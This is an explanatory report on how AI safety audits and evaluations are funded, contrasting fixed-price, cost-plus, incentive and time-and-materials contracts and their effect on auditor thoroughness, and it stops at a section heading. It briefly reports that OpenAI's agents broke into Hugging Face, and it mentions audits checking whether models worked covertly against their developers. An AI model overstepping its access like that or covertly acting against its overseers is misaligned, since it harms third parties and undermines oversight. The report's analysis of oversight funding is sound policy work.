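# Funding models for AI safety research and evaluation paid for by a small number of frontier developers

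## Who buys AI safety work, who does it, and what is being bought

AI safety work is testing and research meant to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most of it concerns the products of frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies do a great deal of safety work in-house. They are also the main potential customers for outsiders who want paid safety work, because they own the models and decide who may examine them before release. A funding model sets out who pays for the work, how the parties set the price, and what the payer may ask for in return.

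Evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models or audit the companies behind them, are few and mostly small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put their number at a few dozen worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Several of the best known are nonprofits. METR studies how far AI systems can act on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), has about 30. Accenture, a much larger consultancy, entered the field in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty. Governments test models too. The US Center for AI Standards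 and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May.

### Three kinds of work

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference matters in a contract. An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It may include evaluations, but it also covers things like security, staff interviews and how the company decides to release a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They judged that audits in this full sense did not exist at the end of 2025, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among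 the first at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

Buyers also pay for evaluation infrastructure and open-ended safety research. Evaluation infrastructure consists of the shared tasks, software, secure facilities and human comparison data that evaluations rely on. Human comparison data records, for example, how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model attempts. Open-ended research addresses questions nobody can answer yet, such as how to read a model's goals from its internal workings. The differences between the three kinds of work directly affect how each can be funded.

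| | Can the buyer specify the result in advance? | Can the buyer judge the quality? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The scope, the standard and the report date, though never the findings | Only in part, since a careless audit and a careful one can both end in a clean report | The developer, and many outsiders who rely on the result |
| Evaluation infrastructure | Largely, as with other software and equipment | Partly, by using it; a test that measures the wrong thing may take years to expose | Every developer and evaluator that uses it |
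| Open-ended research | Only the topic, the team and the duration | Often only long afterwards | Potentially the whole field and the public |

An audit contract can set the questions, staff, duration and form of the reports in advance, but not how long it will take to investigate suspicious evidence. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026, is an example. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. They will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use.

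Many of those who gain from an audit do not pay for it. Brundage and colleagues list business customers and government agencies, which can rely on a shared assessment instead of each testing the model themselves, and insurers, which need some basis for pricing a policy. The developer gains too, if the auditor finds a fault before it becomes an expensive incident or if the report later helps in court. For the customer or insurer who reads it, an audit report is much like what economists call a "credence good", something whose quality the buyer cannot fully check even after buying it, as with much medical treatment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI capabilities that users cannot assess directly, so they have to rely on benchmark scores instead.

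One company's spending on infrastructure also helps its rivals. When Anthropic offered in 2024 to pay outside groups to build evaluations, it said the tools would "benefit the whole ecosystem", as The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* reported. That is admirable, but it also gives each developer a reason to wait for another to pay. Keeping the tools private does not fully solve the problem, because other evaluators then cannot use or check them. If the tools are published, the test tasks can end up in training data, after which a high score means little. Dave and colleagues simulated a move from public benchmarks to ones with hidden tasks, and the gap between scores and user satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it cannot settle how much secrecy is right, but it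 suggests that keeping tests secret has drawbacks as well as benefits.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, sets out four routes for developing evaluations: through a government agency, a government working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, or the AI companies themselves. The choice depends partly on who has the necessary information and skill, and partly on conflicts of interest.

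Goodfire's engagement at OpenAI is closer to research, and nobody could list its findings in advance. Its staff will use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to monitor training and trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of the results, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, but contract work can still produce knowledge that other developers use.

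Agreements often mix these kinds of work. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI describes the outside testing it buys as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, draws a different distinction in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). A confirmatory assessment checks whether the developer's own testing supports its conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that producing test results and judging a company's overall risk are separate jobs that require different skills, and that much of the literature wrongly treats them as one. If so, a single fee for "an evaluation" may cover two jobs with quite different costs.

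### Few buyers

A market with few buyers is an oligopsony, and one with a single buyer is a monopsony. Sellers in these markets have few alternatives, so a buyer can press for a lower price or, as tends to happen in AI evaluation, for terms that suit it. In one well-documented case, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and then received four days, according to its own disclosure and NPR's reporting.

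Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and now a critic of the industry, blamed the rush on companies having "all the bargaining power". One short engagement does not prove that, since a company hurrying to release a product might give its own staff just as little time. But an evaluator with dozens of possible clients could turn down a four-day job more easily than an evaluator with only six.

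Developers have more power over evaluators than the number of buyers suggests, because each developer is the only legitimate source of its own unreleased models. An evaluator that falls out with OpenAI cannot get OpenAI's next model from Google. Developers therefore have leverage even over evaluators they don't pay. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but has said that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have also provided access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of a model).

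Until now the buyers have also been able to decide whether to buy at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% on its criterion for having outsiders replicate evaluations. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants independent testing, the framework provides for it "when available and feasible".

Evaluators can gain bargaining power, however, when they are scarce. If several developers want the same respected evaluator, it can ask for better terms. METR's arrangement with Anthropic may be a sign of this. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator at the company. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. METR, the only evaluator on the highest tier, has six researchers at Anthropic with access on a par with employees. Anthropic can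 ask METR to remove certain kinds of information but cannot veto publication. Demand for evaluators is probably not the only reason for these terms, since Anthropic's chief executive had publicly promised embedded evaluators a month earlier, after a run of incidents and resignations.

### What each side cannot see

Oligopsony concerns bargaining strength, but AI audits also have a principal-agent problem, which would remain even with a hundred buyers. This problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose knowledge or conduct the principal cannot fully observe, as when a homeowner hires a builder. An AI audit involves two such relationships. The developer pays the evaluator and wants good work for its money, while customers, governments and the public rely on both of them for the truth about a model. The people who most need an unwelcome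 finding are therefore not the ones paying for the audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that small assessors can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives bias findings in management's favour.

The developer has hidden information, meaning knowledge the assessor lacks, such as which training runs went wrong and which employees are worried. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under the November agreements OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which staff they speak to. In Apollo's case, it may also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The access is still considerable. ITPro's *OpenAI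 pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the assessment. Some secrecy is also legitimate, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But an assessor who is refused information often cannot tell whether the developer has a real security reason or is hiding an embarrassing document.

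Hidden effort is work, or the lack of it, that the other side cannot observe. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site over three visits, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. If their report had left this out, it would have looked more thorough, and few people outside the team could have told the difference. Effort is hardest to observe when a test finds nothing, because a short search of an unsafe model can produce the same report of "no dangerous behaviour" as a long search of a safe one.

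### Who pays, as far as the record goes

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the closest thing to a full account of who pays for this work. It covers 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and traces each evaluation in them to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68%, or about 353, were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model. The other 166 or so average a little over two per system card.

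The same outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some have received money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these evaluators. Researchers found that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation alone would produce. An evaluator looking for a second or third source of income is therefore likely to find the same few funders.

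The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably misses a good deal. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually engage evaluators under confidential, one-off contracts, and that system cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, which makes it impossible to trace their funders. Work that a developer pays for under a confidentiality clause is especially likely to be missing, so the visible cases of developer funding are probably a minimum. The study also counts an afternoon's benchmark run the same as a four-month investigation, so the 68% share of evaluations could be far from the share of money or effort.

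System cards are also biased because companies choose what goes into them, so a map drawn from them will show little of the work that developers don't want to report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on environmental impact was declining.

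### The White House accord

AI companies used to allow outside audits occasionally and voluntarily, but several have now promised them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It also does not cover every company that might need an auditor, since Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's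 founder attended the meeting without signing (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

Under deadlines announced on 3 December, the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. This sequence is odd because an audit checks against a standard, and the companies are due to hire auditors a month before their own standards are due. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise to hire an auditor without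 receiving a report for years.

An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the accord also has no test of who counts as independent, no auditing method and no duty to publish. The analysis distinguishes auditors hired and paid by the company they examine from those appointed by a public body. Many of these questions will need firmer answers soon, because Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the state's law as requiring large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for these audits.

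At least two of the six signatories have named outside examiners. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November and linked the choice to its commitments under the accord. It is debatable whether these engagements amount to an audit. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a large part of what an audit is for. Anthropic has named METR and Accenture. It pays Accenture directly but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In a statement quoted by CNBC, Anthropic also acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

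### An illustrative market

Suppose six frontier developers each buy one audit a year, and each audit costs $4 million. The market is then worth $24 million a year. It is an oligopsony, a market with few buyers, so if one developer stops buying, auditors collectively lose a sixth of that income. These figures are invented for illustration.

These figures are small compared with some actual funding figures. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion over five years into their joint effort, or at least $200 million a year if they spend it evenly, although that pays for much more than an annual audit. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Developers that have raised tens of billions of dollars can afford $4 million.

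"Expected" cost means the average over the ways the work might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. In the illustrative case, an audit might have an 80% chance of costing $3 million and a 20% chance of costing $8 million because the auditor finds something that takes months to investigate. The expected cost is then 0.8 × $3 million + 0.2 × $8 million = $4 million. The audit itself will cost either $3 million or $8 million, and neither side knows which when they sign.

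## How cost-plus, fixed-price and shared-cost contracts set the payment

Because neither side knows what an audit will cost when they sign, their contract has to settle who pays if the work turns out expensive and who keeps the difference if it turns out cheap. A single formula covers most of the contracts in use:

payment = fixed part + (buyer's share × actual cost)

The buyer pays P = a + bC, where C is the cost that the evaluator incurs and may charge to the contract, a is a sum that does not change with cost, and b is the fraction of each dollar of cost that the buyer repays. The evaluator's profit is P − C = a − (1 − b)C, so each extra dollar it spends on the work changes its profit by b − 1. It loses the whole dollar if b is 0, 50 cents if b is 0.5, and nothing if b is 1.

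The standard definitions of these contracts come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing. The FAR doesn't bind private AI developers, but its definitions are useful to them because the US government has long bought research and complex equipment whose cost nobody could predict. The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025 and has not finished. The council in charge published proposed rules on contract types on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's analysis, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Virtually all agencies already use the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, through "class deviations", which let them depart from the published code. Defense contracting officers have done so since 16 March under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary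 Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026).

### Five ways to set the price

In a firm-fixed-price contract, b is 0. The parties agree on a specification and a price, which stays the same whatever the work costs. The regulation recommends this form for work that the buyer can define clearly and price fairly at the outset. After signing, the buyer checks only what the evaluator delivers and doesn't need to see its accounts. The evaluator keeps all of a $100,000 saving and bears all of a $100,000 overrun.

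Investigations rarely have clear specifications, so the regulation also allows a fixed price for effort. Under a firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract, the buyer pays a set sum for a stated amount of work over a stated period, regardless of the results, and usually gets a report at the end. Apollo Research's engagement at OpenAI would fit this form well, whatever its actual payment terms. The buyer has to check that the promised people put in the promised time. The evaluator cannot profit by finishing early, but it can profit by sending lower-paid people.

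A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract sets b to 1 and a to the fee. The parties estimate the cost and agree on a fee in dollars, and the buyer then pays that fee plus the evaluator's allowable costs (those the contract lets it charge). The fee stays the same whether costs are above or below the estimate, so the evaluator earns nothing by saving money. The buyer therefore needs much more information about the evaluator's costs and work. Under the regulation, the seller must have an accounting system that can separate this contract's costs from those of its other work, and the buyer must assign someone to monitor performance and costs. These requirements are a real burden for an evaluator with a few dozen staff, some of whom may work for several clients in the same week.

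Cost records also cause a problem when the buyer is the company being audited, because time sheets and computing bills show where the auditor has been looking. A developer that sees 400 hours charged to one training run learns something about the findings before the auditor is ready to present them. An independent accountant could check the records instead, and the US government is moving towards a similar arrangement. A September 2026 memo directed the defense department to accept a registered accounting firm's certification of contractors' business systems in place of its own reviews, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026).

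The cost estimate in these contracts also acts as a limit. A contractor that exceeds it without the buyer's approval risks not being reimbursed for the excess. A developer paying for an audit can therefore stop the work by refusing to approve more spending, even if the auditor has just found something suspicious and needs to follow up.

US law limits the fee on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract to 15% of the estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, and to 10% for most other work. Because the limit applies to the estimate, the fee in dollars does not grow when the work costs more than estimated. Federal regulation also bans any fee set as a percentage of actual cost. With such a fee at 10%, b would be 1.1, and the seller would earn ten cents for every extra dollar it spent.

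Under a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, the buyer and the evaluator share savings and overruns. They agree on a target cost, a target fee, a formula for adjusting the fee, and a minimum and maximum fee. If they share costs 50/50, the fee rises by 50 cents for each dollar the evaluator saves below the target cost and falls by 50 cents for each dollar it spends above it. Once the fee reaches its minimum or maximum, the buyer bears all further overruns or keeps all further savings, so the evaluator no longer has a financial incentive to control costs. The buyer needs the same records as for any cost-reimbursement contract. It also has to check the target cost carefully, because an evaluator that persuades it to accept a target $1 million too high gains $500,000 without saving anything.

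A fixed-price incentive contract uses the same kind of sharing formula but caps the total price and sets no minimum profit, so the seller takes a loss if costs rise far enough. The regulation allows this form only if the seller's accounts can support a negotiation over the final cost and both sides have enough cost information at the start to set a firm target. The second condition is hard to meet in AI auditing, which is so new that hardly anyone has a cost history.

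Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays a fixed hourly rate for each category of staff, with overhead and profit included, and repays materials, including computing charges, at cost. The buyer has to check hours, qualifications and receipts. The regulation requires a ceiling price, as well as "appropriate Government surveillance" because the seller has no profit incentive to work efficiently. In the formula, b is above 1 for labour because each hour brings in more than it costs. An evaluator therefore gains by working longer and by using the lowest-paid person who qualifies for a given rate. It may even gain by giving people work that AI agents could do faster, since it earns a profit on the hours and none on the computing.

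### The example worked through

Suppose the illustrative audit has a target cost of $4.0 million, a target fee of $0.4 million, a 50/50 share ratio and, for the fixed-price incentive contract, a ceiling of $5.0 million. The firm fixed price is the target cost plus the target fee, or $4.4 million. In the cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, the fee can range from zero to $0.8 million. For the time-and-materials contract, assume that the only cost is labour, billed at 10% more than it costs the evaluator, with the same $5.0 million ceiling. These figures are all invented. The table gives the payment and the evaluator's profit in millions of dollars.

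| Contract | Payment if the audit costs 3.0 | Profit | Payment if the audit costs 6.0 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | 4.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | −1.6 |
| Cost plus fixed fee | 3.4 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Cost plus incentive fee | 3.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Fixed price incentive | 3.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Time and materials | 3.3 | 0.3 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

Both incentive contracts start from the same calculation. The developer pays the target cost and target fee, plus half of any difference between the actual and target cost:

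P = 4.4 + 0.5 × (C − 4.0) = 2.4 + 0.5C

At a cost of $6.0 million, this formula gives a price of $5.4 million, but the fixed-price incentive contract caps the price at $5.0 million, so the evaluator loses $1.0 million. The price reaches the ceiling when 2.4 + 0.5C = 5.0, which gives C = 5.2. The evaluator bears every dollar of cost above $5.2 million. Procurement specialists call this threshold the point of total assumption. It equals the target cost plus (ceiling price − target price) ÷ buyer's share, which here is 4.0 + (5.0 − 4.4) ÷ 0.5 = 5.2. The evaluator starts losing money before that point, once the cost exceeds $4.8 million.

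Under the cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, $4.8 million is also the cost at which the fee falls to its minimum of zero, and the developer pays all further costs. The two incentive contracts therefore pay the same amount for any cost between $3.2 million and $4.8 million. Soon above that range, they put the risk of further overruns on opposite parties, a difference that a negotiator who looked only at the share ratio would miss.

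Two of the figures for the $6.0 million audit depend on what the developer and evaluator decide during the work. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract pays $6.4 million only if the developer agrees to keep funding the audit beyond the $4.0 million estimate. Under a time-and-materials contract, the bill reaches the ceiling once the evaluator has spent about $4.55 million. The evaluator could then stop and ask for more money. It loses the full $1.0 million only if it finishes the audit at its own expense.

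### When to stop looking

The type of contract also affects how long an auditor keeps searching. The illustrative audit costs $3 million in the ordinary case (80% probability) and $8 million if suspicious evidence needs investigation (20%). At a fixed price of $4.4 million, the auditor makes $1.4 million in the ordinary case and loses $3.6 million in the expensive one. Its expected profit is 0.8 × $1.4 million − 0.2 × $3.6 million = $0.4 million, the same profit it would make under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract.

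The contracts look equal on average but give the auditor very different incentives once it finds suspicious evidence. Suppose it has spent $3 million by then. Under the fixed price, it is $5.0 million better off writing its report now than investigating. The gain from stopping is $3.9 million under the fixed-price incentive contract, $0.8 million under cost plus incentive fee, and nothing under cost plus fixed fee. Most auditors would probably not ignore clear evidence of a dangerous model for money, but the evidence is often unclear, and an auditor facing a loss of $3.6 million has a strong reason to decide that an odd result was a glitch.

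Cost plus fixed fee has the opposite weakness, because the auditor may have no financial reason to finish. Its fee stays at $0.4 million however long the work takes, but the developer keeps paying the auditor's salaries and overheads. A busy auditor would rather move on and earn another fee. One with only six possible clients may have no other work to move on to, and there is always another test to run. Time and materials gives the auditor even more reason to continue, because profit rises with every hour until the bill reaches the ceiling.

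The example also shows that an average cost is not enough to set fair terms. Under the fixed-price incentive contract, the auditor's expected profit is 0.8 × $0.9 million − 0.2 × $3.0 million = $0.12 million, well below the target fee of $0.4 million and the $0.64 million it would expect under cost plus incentive fee. The profit is low because the auditor shares the savings in the common cheap case but bears most of the loss in the rare expensive one. An evaluator that accepts a price ceiling needs to know how high the cost could go, which evaluators in such a new field usually don't know.

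Small evaluators also have reason to avoid fixed prices because they are less able to absorb overruns. *Incentives between Firms and Within* (2001), a review of the economics of incentives, begins with the trade-off between incentives and insurance. A seller that bears more of the cost tries harder to save, but it also carries more risk. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily absorb a $4 million overrun. The same overrun could force a nonprofit with a few dozen staff to lay people off or close, so the nonprofit would need a higher price to accept the risk.

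### Paying for costs that the buyer cannot predict

Laffont and Tirole gave the leading account of how to choose b when the seller knows more than the buyer. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), they studied a regulator who sees a firm's final cost, C, but not its efficiency or its effort to save. In a simplified version, C = β − e, where β is the firm's cost if it makes no effort to save and e is the saving from effort. The buyer sees only C.

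A fixed price gives the firm a strong incentive to cut costs, but the price has to be high enough for an inefficient firm to accept, so an efficient one receives a large windfall. Full reimbursement avoids the windfall but removes the incentive to cut costs. Lecture slides from ISEG, the Lisbon school of economics, present these as the two ends of a range of contracts and explain that the buyer can do better by offering a menu of contracts and letting the firm choose.

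Suppose an efficient auditor can do a job for $3.0 million if it works to keep costs down, or $3.6 million if it doesn't, while a less efficient auditor needs $5.0 million. The developer cannot tell which one it is dealing with, so it offers a choice between a fixed price of $3.5 million and reimbursement of costs plus a fee of $0.2 million. The efficient auditor takes the fixed price and makes $0.5 million, provided that keeping costs down isn't too much trouble. The less efficient auditor would lose $1.5 million at that price, so it chooses reimbursement. The developer therefore pays $3.5 million if the auditor is efficient and $5.2 million if it isn't. A single fixed price that both auditors would accept has to be at least $5.0 million. If the developer offered only reimbursement, it would pay $3.8 million or $5.2 million, so offering the choice saves $0.3 million when the auditor is efficient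 and costs the same when it isn't.

With many possible levels of efficiency, the menu becomes a range of share ratios. As Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise their earlier result, the best way to share overruns is linear, as in P = a + bC. For a buyer that cares only about its own bill, the simplified model gives the share s of each saved dollar that a firm of type β should keep:

s(β) = 1 − [F(β) ÷ f(β)] × ψ″(e)

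F(β) is the probability that a firm's no-effort cost is β or less, f(β) is its density, and ψ″(e) measures how quickly further saving becomes more burdensome for the firm. For the most efficient firm, F is 0 and s is 1, so the contract is fixed-price. Less efficient firms generally keep a smaller share, because strengthening an inefficient firm's incentive makes its contract more attractive to efficient firms, and the buyer then has to pay those firms more to stop them from choosing it.

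The result depends on the product being the same whichever contract the firm chooses. That is roughly true of electricity, but an auditor can choose the fixed price because it works efficiently or because it plans to look less carefully, and the developer sees the same low cost in both cases. The result also depends on what the seller could earn elsewhere. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) shows that simple linear menus may no longer achieve the best outcome when a seller's outside opportunities depend on its type. The most capable AI evaluators have good outside opportunities, since the developers would often like to hire them.

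Annual audits add a problem called the ratchet effect, which Laffont and Tirole discussed in their 1988 paper. If an auditor cuts its cost to $3.0 million this year, the developer will probably lower next year's target, so the auditor has less reason to save now. US defense policy shows how hard this is to avoid. Under an October 2026 memo, contractors keep the savings they make on fixed-price contracts, but the department will consider past efficiencies when it prices the next production lot, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards*.

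### Work that changes after signing

Drawing on evidence from private construction, Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, focused more on what neither side knows yet than on what the seller knows. A buyer can pay for a complete design before work starts, or leave gaps and deal with changes later. Under a fixed price, the buyer must negotiate each change with a seller who has already started and can demand a high price. Under cost-plus, the seller does the extra work and bills for it. A complete design costs more for a more complex project, so buyers leave more gaps. Bajari and Tadelis showed that buyers should then prefer cost-plus, even though it weakens the seller's incentive to save.

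This seems to describe an AI audit better than a menu of contracts does. An auditor may learn in the second week that the developer trained the model in an unexpected way, or that the necessary logs don't exist. Under a fixed price, the developer can answer every new line of inquiry by saying it is outside the scope.

Evidence from highway paving supports the emphasis on changes. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimated that the costs of adapting paving contracts after signing averaged about 10% of the winning bid. The distortions from private information and local market power were much smaller. On a $4.4 million audit, 10% would be $0.44 million, slightly more than the whole fee. Auditing an AI company is far less routine than paving a road, so the cost of changes may well be higher in an audit, but this study can't be used to estimate how much higher.

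Competition between bidders is unlikely to solve the pricing problem. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (2009), Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Their results suggest that auctions can stifle early conversations in which a contractor helps improve the design, and that they may work badly when projects are complex, designs are incomplete and bidders are few. AI audits have all three features, so a developer that puts an audit out to tender might get a low price for a badly chosen set of tests.

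US policy has moved towards fixed prices. An executive order of April 2026 made them the default for government purchases. Agency heads must now approve a written justification for most large contracts of other kinds, above thresholds that range from $10 million for most agencies to $100 million for the defense department. A $4 million audit would fall below every threshold. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) also lists research and development among the exceptions. The policy is designed to discourage cost-plus contracts but still leaves room for them in work that resembles AI safety research.

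### Cheap work and careful work

Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 theory of multitask incentives covers jobs in which the buyer can measure only part of the seller's work. If a seller divides its effort between saving money, which the buyer can see, and being thorough, which it can't, a strong reward for saving draws effort away from thoroughness. The best contract may therefore offer weak rewards or none for the part the buyer can measure. *Incentives between Firms and Within* calls these "get what you pay for" problems. The theory is an argument against a fixed price for an audit. It is also an argument against paying an auditor for each fault it finds, because the auditor would report many small faults, which are easier to find than one serious one.

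Hart, Shleifer and Vishny reached a similar conclusion in 1997 while studying whether governments should hire private companies to run prisons. In their model, a contractor working for a fixed price can cut costs in ways the contract doesn't forbid, and some of these cuts damage quality. If e is now the effort that goes into cutting costs, the savings are c(e) and the resulting damage is d(e). The best level of effort for everyone together is where c′(e) − d′(e) = 1, because the last unit of effort then saves just enough to cover its own cost and the damage. The contractor doesn't bear the damage, so it continues until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. In an audit, this could mean interviewing fewer employees or accepting a summary instead of reading the underlying logs.

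In their model, private contractors also have a stronger incentive to find better ways of doing the work, so the case for keeping work in-house is strongest when cost-cutting does serious damage and innovation matters little. Bajari and Tadelis also applied their model to the choice between making and buying in an earlier working paper, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, and concluded that in-house production suits the most complex products. Developers already do most evaluations themselves, but doing an audit in-house defeats its purpose, because outsiders take an audit seriously when someone other than the developer did it.

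Letting the buyer judge quality afterwards does not help much either. Under an award-fee contract, the buyer grades the work and sets part of the fee based on the grade. The regulation allows this when a job is too complex or uncertain for objective targets, which fits AI safety research quite well. The buyer must set its criteria in advance and record the basis for each award, but it makes the decision at its sole discretion. In an audit, the audited company would grade its auditor, and broad criteria would let it reduce the fee after an unwelcome report.

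### Which contract for which work

An audit probably needs two kinds of payment. A fixed price can cover the planning, standard tests, interviews and report, because the parties can specify them. It should preferably come with a minimum number of staff hours, so that the auditor cannot save money by doing less. A separate part of the contract should repay the auditor's costs for investigating suspicious evidence, with no added fee. *FAR Overhaul* encourages agencies to look for a portion of the work they can buy at a fixed price when the whole is unsuitable for one.

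In the illustrative case, the developer might pay $3.3 million for a core audit that costs $3.0 million, and reimburse another $5.0 million if the auditor has to investigate. The auditor makes $0.3 million either way, so it gains nothing by stopping early or inventing a reason to continue. With a 20% chance of an investigation, the developer's expected payment is $3.3 million + 0.2 × $5.0 million = $4.3 million. The weak point is the decision to start the investigation, because if the developer has to approve it, the developer can still stop the auditor when an investigation is most needed.

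The right contract for evaluation infrastructure varies more with what is being bought. A buyer can list and check the features of a secure computing facility or testing software, so a fixed price works well. If nobody has built anything quite like it before, an incentive contract with a ceiling works better. Maintenance suits a time-and-materials contract with a cap. Test tasks and human comparison data are harder to buy, because a builder that earns a set price per task will write tasks that are quick to write, whether or not they measure the right thing. Paying a good team for a period of work is safer, though the buyer gives up some control over the quantity.

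A target cost means little in open-ended research, because a team that spends less than planned may have learned less. A level-of-effort contract suits this work, as does the "term" form of cost plus fixed fee, in which the seller works at a specified level for a set period and receives its fee if the buyer finds the work satisfactory. Grants and prizes are alternatives to these contracts.

Under the regulation, buyers should not stay on cost reimbursement for long once experience gives them a basis for firmer prices. The first one or two annual audits might be cost-plus, with a fixed price for the core of later ones. How far buyers can move to fixed prices depends on how quickly the models change. Cost records from an audit of last year's chatbot may be little help in estimating the cost of auditing a company that runs thousands of AI agents.

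All of these theories assume that the buyer wants the work done well, which fits AI audits badly. A homeowner dislikes a leaking roof, and a government presumably dislikes a badly run prison, but a developer may be content with an audit that finds little, at least in the short run. In the theories, cutting quality to save money harms the buyer, who therefore has a reason to avoid contracts that encourage it. In an audit, most of that harm may fall on customers and the public, who did not negotiate the contract, so the developer has less reason to pay more for a type of contract that lets the auditor keep looking.

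## Why evaluation work overruns its budget, and who pays the excess

An evaluation budget mainly covers the use of AI models, staff, human comparison runs, expert graders, secure facilities and repeat testing when the model changes. Evaluators rarely publish full budgets, but they and the developers have released enough figures to show which of these costs are growing.

### What an evaluation costs

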